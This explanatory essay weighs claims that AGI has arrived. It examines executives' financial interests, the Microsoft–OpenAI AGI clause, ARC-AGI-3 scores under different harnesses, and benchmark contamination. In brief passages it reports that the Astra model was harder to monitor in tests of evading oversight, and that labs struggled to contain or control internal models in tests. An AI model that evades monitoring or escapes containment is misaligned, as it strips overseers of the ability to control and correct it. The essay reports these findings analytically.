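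Nadella argued that if a model learns from all the work its corporate customers do with it, it improves with each new customer, and the most popular model pulls ahead of its rivals. That model could then expand beyond software. "It'll be a healthcare company," he said, or a financial one. The model's owner would capture the value of what employees know, and human capital would collapse into what he called "token capital" (tokens are the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge for use). Eventually there would be "only capital and there's no labor", and he argued that nobody in a democracy could win an election on those terms.

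Nearly every step of this argument is conditional. Nadella conceded that the outcome is serious enough to plan for, but he did not say that AGI had arrived or when it would, and he did not withdraw his remark about benchmarks. He also said he did not think models such as Anthropic's Claude are conscious. He follows Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, who thinks companies should not give models rights, though Nadella added that he was not dogmatic about it.

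Still, Nadella had changed his mind about the scenario. When Patel put almost the same one to him in 2025, at least one listener took his answer to mean he didn't believe it. By November 2026, Nadella himself was describing it as a danger.

In December he returned to costs in a LinkedIn essay, writing that current models are already capable enough for much everyday office work and that companies should ask "how much intelligence the task is worth". He borrowed the idea from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1961 that each extra search for information brings a smaller return. One of his examples is a small program that Microsoft and its customers use to decide whether a job needs a large model. It chooses from a fixed set of options in milliseconds. *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026) describes the essay.

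The essay is in tension with the November warning, because if a cheap model is good enough for most work, the owner of the best one will find it hard to take over the economy. But both imply that customers should not depend on a single model, and Microsoft has commercial reasons to want customers to believe that.

### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract with a clause under which the arrival of AGI would have changed what each company owned and owed. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause through the companies' announcements.

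When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. Microsoft could sell products that used them, but its commercial rights would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. The contract became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the contract's definition of AGI, which is nearly identical to the charter's and just as vague about which humans and which work it means.

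That vagueness mattered because OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. People saw this power as leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too soon (Fortune, October 2025). Microsoft had a lot to lose. Nadella testified in the Musk case that his company could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it gave up computing resources that its own AI teams could have used. "We were outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development," he said, and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" (GeekWire).

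Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion, according to a report by The Information that Willison quotes. That test measures profit rather than ability, so a brilliant system with no paying customers might never count as AGI.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could no longer declare AGI on its own; an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. According to Microsoft (2025), OpenAI would then stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI could offer developers access to its models outside Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft would keep non-exclusive rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even for models built after AGI, so it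 no longer risked losing all its rights. The revenue share was 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. In a year when OpenAI took in, say, $30 billion, a verified declaration would have saved it about $6 billion.

Six months later, on 27 April 2026, a new agreement removed the contractual consequences of reaching AGI. It immediately ended the exclusive rights that AGI would have ended. Microsoft (2026) said that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took those words to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Verge concluded the same.

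| What was at stake | October 2025: if the panel verified AGI | April 2026: whatever happens with AGI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Stop | Continue through 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | End | Already over |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Continues to 2032, without exclusivity | Continues to 2032, without exclusivity |

While the clause was in force, a declaration of AGI would have helped OpenAI and hurt Microsoft. Nadella made his remark about "self-claiming some AGI milestone" in February 2025, when OpenAI could still end Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI on its own. He had a financial reason to call such claims nonsense. He also gave an argument, and his financial interest doesn't affect whether it is sound.

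### What each kind of company gains from belief in AGI

A chipmaker gains from belief in AGI because its customers have to buy computing power before they know how much they will need. Suppose a cloud company is deciding whether to build a $10 billion data centre. After running costs, it expects the centre to earn $8 billion if AI remains a helpful assistant and $30 billion if AI can take over whole jobs. If the company gives the second outcome a 5% chance, its expected earnings are about $9.1 billion, less than the cost of building, so it does not build. At 10%, they are $10.2 billion, so it builds and orders the chips. A small rise in the customer's estimate is therefore enough for the chipmaker to make the sale, even if the customer doesn't believe AGI has arrived.

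Nvidia also makes money whichever lab wins, so Huang can congratulate OpenAI sincerely. He would gain less if the labs stopped needing Nvidia's chips. OpenAI has designed its own chip, called Jalapeño, and Brockman spent part of the Stratechery interview giving assurances that Nvidia remains OpenAI's preferred partner.

Software companies are in a different position because they sell products that combine a model with other things. Suppose an employer pays $100 per worker each month for an AI office assistant. If only one model is good enough to run it, the model's maker can demand $70 of that, leaving the software company $30. If five models would do equally well, competition might push the model's price down to $15, and the software company would keep $85. Ben Thompson, interviewing Brockman, said Microsoft wants models to be interchangeable while it holds on to the customer's files and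 history.

A single model far ahead of the rest would threaten this business because its maker could raise the price or sell directly to employers, bypassing Microsoft. Nadella gave his November warning about a monopoly after another reporter asked about Anthropic's new products for office work, a market in which Microsoft is the established seller.

A lab, by contrast, gains if customers and investors believe that its newest model is far better than its rivals' models, because it sells access to its best model and needs investors to pay for the next one. Fried noted that Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in a week when Anthropic, Meta and Google were also updating their leading models. Siegler read the announcement as marketing. According to Fortune, many researchers had taken the same view of AI leaders' predictions in early 2025. But talk of AGI can also hurt a lab. Many people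 already feared that AI was advancing faster than society could adjust, and a company that says it has matched the human mind gives governments another reason to regulate it.

### Does a financial interest make a claim false?

Huang sells chips, so he would have a reason to say that AGI had arrived whether or not it was true. His statement is therefore weak evidence either way, although people sometimes treat interests like his as proof that AGI has not arrived.

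Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI has arrived by some agreed definition. They also think there is a 90% chance that Huang would announce it if it were true, and an 80% chance that he would announce it if it were false. By Bayes' rule, his announcement should raise their estimate only to about 33%. If an expert with nothing to gain had an 80% chance of announcing it if it were true and only a 10% chance if it were false, that expert's announcement should raise the estimate to about 77%. Huang's interest makes his announcement much weaker evidence that AGI has arrived, but it does not make the announcement evidence that AGI hasn't arrived.

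For the same reason, a statement against the speaker's own interest deserves more weight. When OpenAI launched Astra, it admitted that the model was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. Altman acknowledged in August 2025 that GPT-5, which his company had just released, could not learn continuously on its own. Neither admission helps sell a product, except perhaps by making the company look honest.

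Executives' interests are also weak evidence of why they say what they do, because it is easy to find an interest that would explain the opposite claim. Nadella's doubts suit a software company. But the October 2025 agreement left Microsoft with about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and critics could have pointed to that stake if he had announced that AGI was near. Hassabis says AGI is still two or three years off, which implies that no rival has built it. If he had said AGI was here, people would have said he was promoting Google's own models.

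The AGI clause is a better test, because it tied money to a particular statement and then stopped. If the contract drove OpenAI's claims, the company would have pressed its AGI claims hardest while the clause was in force and lost interest afterwards. Instead, Altman called the term unhelpful in August 2025, when OpenAI could still have used it against Microsoft, and Brockman said "I do think we're there" in September 2026, four months after the clause ended.

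So the hope of escaping the contract does not explain Brockman's claim, although the hope of selling Astra might. The end of the clause also made the claim less risky. Before April, if OpenAI's president had said that the company had reached AGI, Microsoft's lawyers would have wanted to know whether he was making a formal declaration, and experts might have had to rule on it. By September he could say it to reporters and call it a "spiritual concept" when they asked for details. Altman made his own "spiritual statement" while the clause was in force, and he took it back within days.

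Executives can also stand to gain from AGI and sincerely believe in it. Brockman says he became excited about AI when he read Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, while he was first learning to program. He ran a reading group on AI at Stripe, the payments company where he worked, and left in 2015 to start OpenAI. His belief in AGI came first and led to the large stake he now has in it. The same is probably true of many people at AI labs, and probably few executives make claims they privately doubt. They could still be wrong, and people who have built a career on an idea may find it hard to judge it objectively.

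### What insiders can see

Executives see new models before anyone else does, an advantage over their critics that partly offsets their bias. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November with the weaker GPT-3.5 and did not release GPT-4 until the following March. For more than half a year, anyone outside OpenAI who judged AI by the company's public products was judging an older model.

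In April 2026 Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had "line of sight to much better models coming this year". Astra came out that September, which suggests his claim was more than a sales pitch.

The gap between the companies' internal and public models may now be large. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have had trouble containing or controlling them in internal tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believed their company could safely release its strongest models. Financial interest does not easily explain these claims, since a company cannot earn much from a product that its own staff do not want released. Such claims can still be good publicity, because a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. But OpenAI had already credited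 its proof on the Navier–Stokes problem to an internal model more capable than Astra, so there was other evidence that such models exist.

All this is a stronger reason to listen to what insiders expect in the next few months than to accept their verdict on AGI. An engineer who has used an unreleased model knows more than an outsider about what it can do, but no more about whether AGI should mean competence at office work or the ability to rediscover general relativity. And a model that is "far more powerful" than Astra does not necessarily meet any of the definitions.

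People who know a model well can also misjudge its effects. Before the launch of ChatGPT, OpenAI had to pay its 200 or so testers to use it. Brockman and his colleagues already had GPT-4 and saw mostly flaws in the older model behind ChatGPT, so he did not expect people to love it. Demand then broke every system OpenAI had, starting with the login page. He has also noticed engineers overestimating how soon AI will do a job for them. When they put the job off in that hope, he said, it always takes "a little bit longer than you expect".

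Insiders also disagree with one another. Hassabis sees Google's unreleased models and thinks AGI is two or three years away, while Brockman sees OpenAI's and thinks it is here. Nadella, whom people often treat as an outside sceptic, may also have known more than most. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's confidential research, which the companies said included models "intended for internal deployment or research only". If private evidence settled the question, these three men should be closer to agreement. They disagree partly because they define AGI differently, and perhaps partly because the models they have seen differ, which outsiders cannot check.

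Outsiders don't have to take OpenAI's word for the score Brockman cited for Astra, because ARC Prize ran the test itself and published the results with both harnesses. Brockman's interests could have affected only which score he quoted and what he concluded from it.

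## The argument from benchmark scores, tested on ARC-AGI-3

Brockman cited Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 when he welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Getting from the score to that conclusion takes several premises:

1. The reported score is accurate.
2. The score reflects the model and not its harness.
3. The test measures general ability.
4. Scores will keep rising.

So AGI is here, or near.

To support the claim that AGI is here, a benchmark score must be accurate, high enough to count, and from a test of general ability. How fast scores rose before that doesn't matter. The claim that AGI is near depends on the trend in scores. They can start low, but they have to keep rising, and the past scores have to be comparable with one another.

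A change of harness weakens the claim about trend more than the claim about what a system can do now. If a school first allows calculators in the year its maths results jump, the results may be valid, but the jump is poor evidence that the pupils got better at maths. Similarly, a high score with a new harness may fairly measure what a system can do now and still exaggerate how much the model has improved.

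ARC-AGI-3 is useful for testing the argument from benchmark scores because Astra's two scores come from the same private games with different harnesses. The accuracy of these scores is less of a concern than that of OpenAI's own launch figures, several of which the company revised.

### From puzzles to games

Chollet released the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per task. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules in each task, and people need about five minutes per task.

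Every task was different, so a model could not pass by memorising answers. ARC Prize suspects that some models had trained on imitation puzzles instead, partly because Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning during a test. ARC tasks use these colour codes, but *ARC-AGI-3* notes that the prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor the benchmark.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one public game, the player has to discover that one key rotates a bucket and another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to copy a pattern shown in the corner.

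The games in ARC-AGI-3 contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and green never means "go". The screen changes only when the player moves, so fast reflexes don't help. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers had software press keys at random for a million moves to check that nobody could win the later levels by luck.

### The human baseline and the score

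ARC Prize recruited members of the public to play candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. It recorded 2,893 attempts by 486 people at 414 games, most of which did not make it into the benchmark. Participants earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They got no instructions and only one attempt at each game, and a typical attempt lasted about seven minutes.

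Many human attempts at ARC-AGI-3 games failed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried the easiest one finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried one of the hardest did.

The baseline for each level comes only from the people who finished that level. ARC Prize takes their median number of moves, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number of people finished. It originally used the second-best player's count, but changed the rule because one lucky early choice could decide a level. This change and a higher limit on the credit for each level together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

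If ten people try a game and five finish its fourth level, in 22, 26, 30, 41 and 58 moves, the baseline is 30. The scoring rule squares the ratio of baseline moves to the model's moves, so a model that takes 40 moves gets (30 ÷ 40)², or about 56%. A model that takes 15 moves would get 400%, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* limits the credit for any level to 115%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. If the model matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes 40 moves on the fourth and never finishes the fifth, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.5625) ÷ 15, or 55%. The benchmark score is the average over all the games, with each game's score capped at 100%.

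The baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck, so the average tester scored far below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average score on the public games at 48%, based on ARC Prize's game logs.

*momom2's Shortform* called ARC Prize's contrast between "100% human-solvable" and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had picked a measure to get a striking result. The complaint is partly fair, since the 100% refers to games that at least two people finished, while the AI figure is an average that also penalises slow play. A demanding baseline makes a low AI score less informative, but it also makes a high score more impressive, and by September the dispute was about high scores.

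### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. In September Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with what ARC Prize calls the provider adapter. The adapter uses the memory features that a model's maker designed for it.

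By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The list gives one score per model and doesn't name the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives some of the missing details from the foundation's December results. GPT-6.2 Astra got its 100% with the adapter and scored 70.3% without it. The best score with the standard harness was Fable 5.2's 81.2%, so the higher scores listed for Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon must also have come from the adapter.

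| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | No result |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | No result |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | No result |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% (inferred) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | No result | 99.1% (inferred) |
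| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness even changes which model scores best. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by about two points with the adapter but trails by 11 points without the adapter. The test is nearly saturated with the adapter, while the standard harness still clearly separates the leading models.

### What the adapter keeps between moves

Recent models reason at length before they reply, and most of that reasoning is hidden from the user. In ARC-AGI-3, a model reasons before each move and then sends a reply containing the move and any notes to keep. The standard harness carries the reply forward but discards the hidden reasoning. ARC Prize told models in its original prompt that the entire reply would carry over, so a model could save a thought by writing it in the reply.

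The adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, so a plan made on one move is still available on the next. Suppose a model presses a key and a red gate turns. It reasons that the key probably turns every red gate, that trying it near the next one would confirm this, and that the shortest route would then run through the middle of the screen. It sends its next move with the note "gate turned". The standard harness keeps only that note from its reasoning, so one move later the model must work out the plan again.

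In long games, the adapter also uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. The official harness that OpenAI examined in July instead deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell there was room for about 42 screens. A model could therefore lose the record of the moves from which it had learned the rules.

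OpenAI tried both settings on GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, ARC Prize found that it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished more than three times as fast.

Developers can also set how much Astra reasons before it replies, and this mattered far more without the adapter:

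| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The 61-point gain in the first row is surprising. If the model did no hidden reasoning at that setting, the adapter had none to keep, so most of the gain must have come from the better handling of long games. Astra also did worse on the standard harness with a little reasoning than with none, which is odd. Perhaps a model without hidden reasoning does more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps, but this is a guess.

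The loss of reasoning may also explain some failures that looked like weak intelligence. In May, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had both scored under 0.5%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-5.5 would find the right idea about a game and then drift into comparing the game with Tetris, Frogger and Pong. ARC Prize concluded that GPT-5.5 had trouble condensing what it saw into a theory, but a player who forgot their reasoning after every move might behave the same way. OpenAI says this analysis prompted it to examine Sol's games, where it traced much of the confusion to the harness.

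Memory would not have fixed every failure. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves while using the false theory that a click teleported its character. It applied a version of that theory to the second level and never recovered, so keeping more of its reasoning might only have preserved the mistake.

### Comparing scores fairly

OpenAI's launch table for Astra listed Astra's score of 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI explained in a footnote that Astra had run with OpenAI's harness, which changed two settings, but did not mention that Sol had run with the standard one. The comparison spread widely, and TNW later admitted repeating it without the caveat in its launch coverage.

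The 92-point difference comes from two changes, a better model and a better harness. With the standard harness for both models, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 55 points that cannot come from the adapter. The other 37 points appear only when Astra is run with the adapter. So about 40% of the gain in OpenAI's table came from the harness.

Comparing the two models with the adapter would also be fair, but ARC Prize has not published a score for Sol with it. The nearest figure is OpenAI's own 38.3%, which comes from the public games, while Astra's 99.9% comes from private ones. It is unclear which set is harder, because the benchmark's paper describes the private games as harder and ARC Prize's testing policy now describes the public games as harder. Sol did worse on the private games with the standard harness, which fits the paper. Astra is much better than Sol whichever set is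 harder, and if Sol also does worse on the private games with the adapter, it would score below 38.3% on them and Astra's lead would be more than 60 points.

The comparison with Claude Opus 5 is less reliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If it did, the "standard" conditions were slightly different for the two companies and gave Opus 5 an advantage over Sol in July.

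The standard harness gives the better series for judging the claim about trend. The best score rose from 0.5% in March to 30.2% in July, 62.7% in September and 81.2% in November. That is extremely fast, and the adapter cannot explain it. Switching to adapter scores in September would make the curve reach the ceiling two months earlier and hide the improvement since then.

### Which harness is fairer?

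The best argument for the adapter is that people keep their memory between moves. ARC Prize's testers had no notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment before. The standard harness gives a model a notepad but no memory of its own thoughts, which would be a strange way to test how well a person learns a game.

OpenAI adds that it trains its models to use retained reasoning and runs them that way in its own products. When OpenAI published Sol's improved score in July, Chollet mostly accepted the argument. He objects to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He considers general settings fair if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and every customer can use them, and both settings meet these conditions. Chollet saw a "potential parity issue" when different companies use different settings, but he can accept that if testers report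 the settings and the cost.

One reason to keep the standard harness is that it gives every company's model the same interface, so a difference in scores is less likely to come from software. It also makes the model's working notes visible, whereas even ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

The foundation's more philosophical reason is that a future AGI should win with the standard harness, because that harness supplies all the information a player needs. A person with severe amnesia who knew that their notes would survive could learn to write good ones. On this view, a model that fails to write down its plan has made an error of judgement that a generally intelligent system should not make.

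Under the amnesia argument, AI must meet a standard that ARC Prize's testers never had to meet. The adapter is a fairer test of whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person. The standard harness is better for comparing models. It also tests the ability to decide what information to keep, which any system eventually needs in long jobs.

ARC Prize originally planned to use no harness for official scores, partly because of an experiment in which outside researchers built harnesses around three public games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game the researchers had not seen, but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that such purpose-built harnesses contain too much human insight about particular games for the scores to reveal much about the model.

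Later harnesses worked more widely. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and then use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 95.4% with no change to its weights. The higher score is somewhat inflated because the researchers reran games with scores below 80 and kept the better result.

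A smaller model can also do well this way. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model whose weights anyone can download. The entry ran on a single graphics card and kept confirmed rules, failed guesses and reusable scripts in files. It scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard. That is higher than Astra's score with the standard harness, but the games were different and Frieder had designed the system for the contest.

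The premise that a score reflects the model and not its harness is therefore false as stated, because Astra's 99.9% reflects both Astra and the way its memory was managed. TNW objects that OpenAI sells a model, whereas an assembled system got the score. This objection matters to developers who use Astra without those memory settings, but it matters less to the dispute about AGI, because the adapter contains nothing about the games and uses features that any developer can turn on. Astra's result does fit a revised premise, that the score reflects what a model can do with general-purpose software.

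### What ARC Prize concluded

Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested, in a comment that OpenAI published with the launch. The foundation also admitted that it had wrongly expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even after it could finish the games. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

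The recordings gave ARC Prize another reason to take the result seriously. In a separate test, a harness let Astra run code, and it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program to find routes, then added the rules of combat, and then a model of how the patrols moved. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. ARC Prize treats this as the combined performance of Astra and its tools, since the human testers had no such help.

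In a post that Chollet and Knoop both reviewed, the foundation still declined to call Astra AGI because the games are so narrow. It accepted the adapter result and credited Astra with matching people on the benchmark's own measure. ARC Prize's objection would apply even if Astra had scored 100% with both harnesses, so it differs from the argument of critics who cite the 62.7% to rebut OpenAI.

Its measure of efficiency is also narrow, because it counts moves and not cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 private games, or about $340 per game, while the human testers cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses. Astra learned the games from fewer moves than the baseline, but at many times the price. Prices for a given level of performance usually fall, so this price gap may not last long.

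ARC Prize still says that AGI has not arrived, although models have closed the gap with human players on ARC-AGI-3. This is consistent with its earlier position, but critics could accuse it of changing its standard, because when it released its data on human players it wrote that "We do not yet have AGI" and called the data "the receipt". *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the benchmark as an attempt to find tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", and success on one set of such tasks cannot show that no others exist.

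The foundation could avoid conceding for as long as it can think of new tests, so it matters whether those tests stay easy for ordinary people. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, a test of invention with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027. Most people rarely have an idea that nobody has had before. If a typical person fails the new test, an AI's failure will be much weaker evidence that it hasn't reached human level.

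### The precedent of o3

ARC Prize had welcomed a breakthrough before. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within a set budget, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Earlier models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* called o3's result a "step-function increase in AI capabilities", almost the same phrase the foundation later used for Astra.

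The version OpenAI released in April 2025 differed from the one ARC Prize had tested earlier. In ARC Prize's tests, the released version scored 41% and 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at two levels of effort, but no more than 3% on the new ARC-AGI-2 at either level. People found the new tasks harder than the old ones but could still solve them, so a strong score on ARC-AGI-1 had not shown that the model could generally solve visual puzzles at a human level.

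That could be a warning about Astra, but the o3 result was also a real sign of what was coming. ARC Prize (2025) later credited the benchmark with detecting the arrival of models that reason before they answer, and companies then built useful coding agents on that ability. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly too. By July 2026, fifteen months after o3 failed that test, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on it, though ARC Prize's suspicions about training on similar puzzles also apply to that score.

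### How much one score should change a person's mind

As with Huang's announcement, how much a saturated benchmark changes someone's beliefs depends on how likely they thought saturation was if AGI were *not* near. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

Someone might think there is a 25% chance that AGI is near, by whatever definition they prefer. They might also think a test like ARC-AGI-3 has a 90% chance of being saturated if AGI is near, and a 60% chance if it is not. Out of 1,000 possible worlds that fit those beliefs, AGI is near in 250, and the test is saturated in 225 of those. The test is also saturated in 450 of the other 750 worlds. AGI is therefore near in 225 of the 675 worlds with a saturated test, so seeing the test saturated should raise their estimate from 25% to 33%.

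If the 60% were 10% and the other numbers stayed the same, the test would be saturated in 75 of the 750 worlds where AGI is not near. AGI would then be near in 225 of the 300 worlds with a saturated test, so the same score should raise their belief to 75%.

Much of the disagreement about Astra's score could stem from different estimates of that one number. People who remember o3 have some reason to set it high, because o3 did very well on one version of the benchmark and failed the next. The results with purpose-built harnesses also support a high estimate, since a much weaker model can score over 90% on the public games if people build the right software around it. But Astra played private games with a harness not designed for them, and it used fewer moves than ARC Prize had thought an AI would need. Someone who shared the foundation's expectation in March should find the score surprising,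 and should probably choose a figure well below 60%.

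## Whether published scores can be trusted

ARC Prize ran its own test of Astra, on games it had kept private. Most published scores have weaker support, because the company that built a model usually tests it and decides which results to publish. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a study of 40 reports on open-weight models (models that anyone can download), found outside evaluations in only eight. Twenty-two of the reports copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, so a gap between two models' scores might only reflect different test conditions.

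A score is accurate if the model would get about the same result, with the same settings, on similar tasks it had never seen. Scores can be too high or too low.

### Luck

Suppose a model solves 60 of the 100 held-out train tasks. The team wants to know how it handles train journeys in general, and these 100 are only a sample. The standard error of the score is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 50% to 70%. With 1,000 tasks and the same score, the interval would run from about 57% to 63%.

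Some well-known benchmarks are smaller than this. The hardest tier of FrontierMath has 43 problems, two of them public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Astra's score of 97.6% is consistent with 40 correct answers on the 41 private problems, and the 87.8% that OpenAI lists for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is consistent with 36. Luck could produce this four-problem gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the gap between the top models is shrinking, so errors of this size affect the rankings more than they used to.

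A model's score varies when it repeats the same tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and a model always solves 50 of them, never solves 30, and solves the other 20 half the time. Its average score is 60%, with a standard deviation between runs of about 2.2 points. A company that runs it five times and publishes the best result can expect to report 62.6%, or 64.2% with 20 runs. If the model instead had a 60% chance of solving each task, the best of five runs would average almost 66%.

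A simple way to reduce the effect of luck on a score is to publish the average of several runs. Epoch AI, the research group that built FrontierMath, runs most models 16 times on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. In 2024 it measured 55%, give or take 3 points, for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a published score of 65%. Luck can't plausibly explain a ten-point gap, which Epoch AI attributed to different settings.

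### Contamination

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. In each of its 500 tasks, a model reads a description of a problem in an open-source Python program and writes a fix, which hidden tests then check. But the programs, the problems and the human programmers' fixes are all on the public web, where AI companies collect training data.

*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes two common checks for contamination. One compares a model's scores on problems published before and after its training data ends. DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's GPT-4o did much worse on newer problems from the programming site LeetCode, which suggests the older ones were in their training data. This check is noisy when there are few new problems. The other searches the training data for the text of the tasks, but it misses paraphrases, and outsiders rarely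 have access to the data.

OpenAI tried a third method, getting models to recite the answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes giving GPT-5 up to 15 turns per task to draw out what three other models remembered. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, recited the fix, including the line numbers.

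A model that can recite a task has seen it before, but this doesn't prove that seeing it raised the model's score. OpenAI's better evidence is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's researchers considered almost impossible. In one, passing the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly call for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it knew which version of the program had introduced the setting. If memory explains all 31 successes, contamination on those tasks added about six points to GPT-5.2's overall score, and contamination on the other tasks added an unknown amount.

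OpenAI also had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. Many of the flawed tasks had tests that rejected correct fixes. A model that hadn't memorized answers would therefore struggle to score above 84%. The best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Further gains that close to 84% would increasingly reflect memorization, and OpenAI stopped reporting the score.

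OpenAI had a similar worry about ExploitBench, on which Astra scored 100%, so it built a version from 20 software flaws that became known between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that version. Memorization may not explain the whole drop, because OpenAI warns that some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit fully under the test's conditions. OpenAI mentions only the 100% score in the opening of its announcement.

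### Publishing the best of many versions

The leaderboard Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operator, LMArena, converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which accounts for each opponent's strength. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes, and a 17-point lead about 52%.

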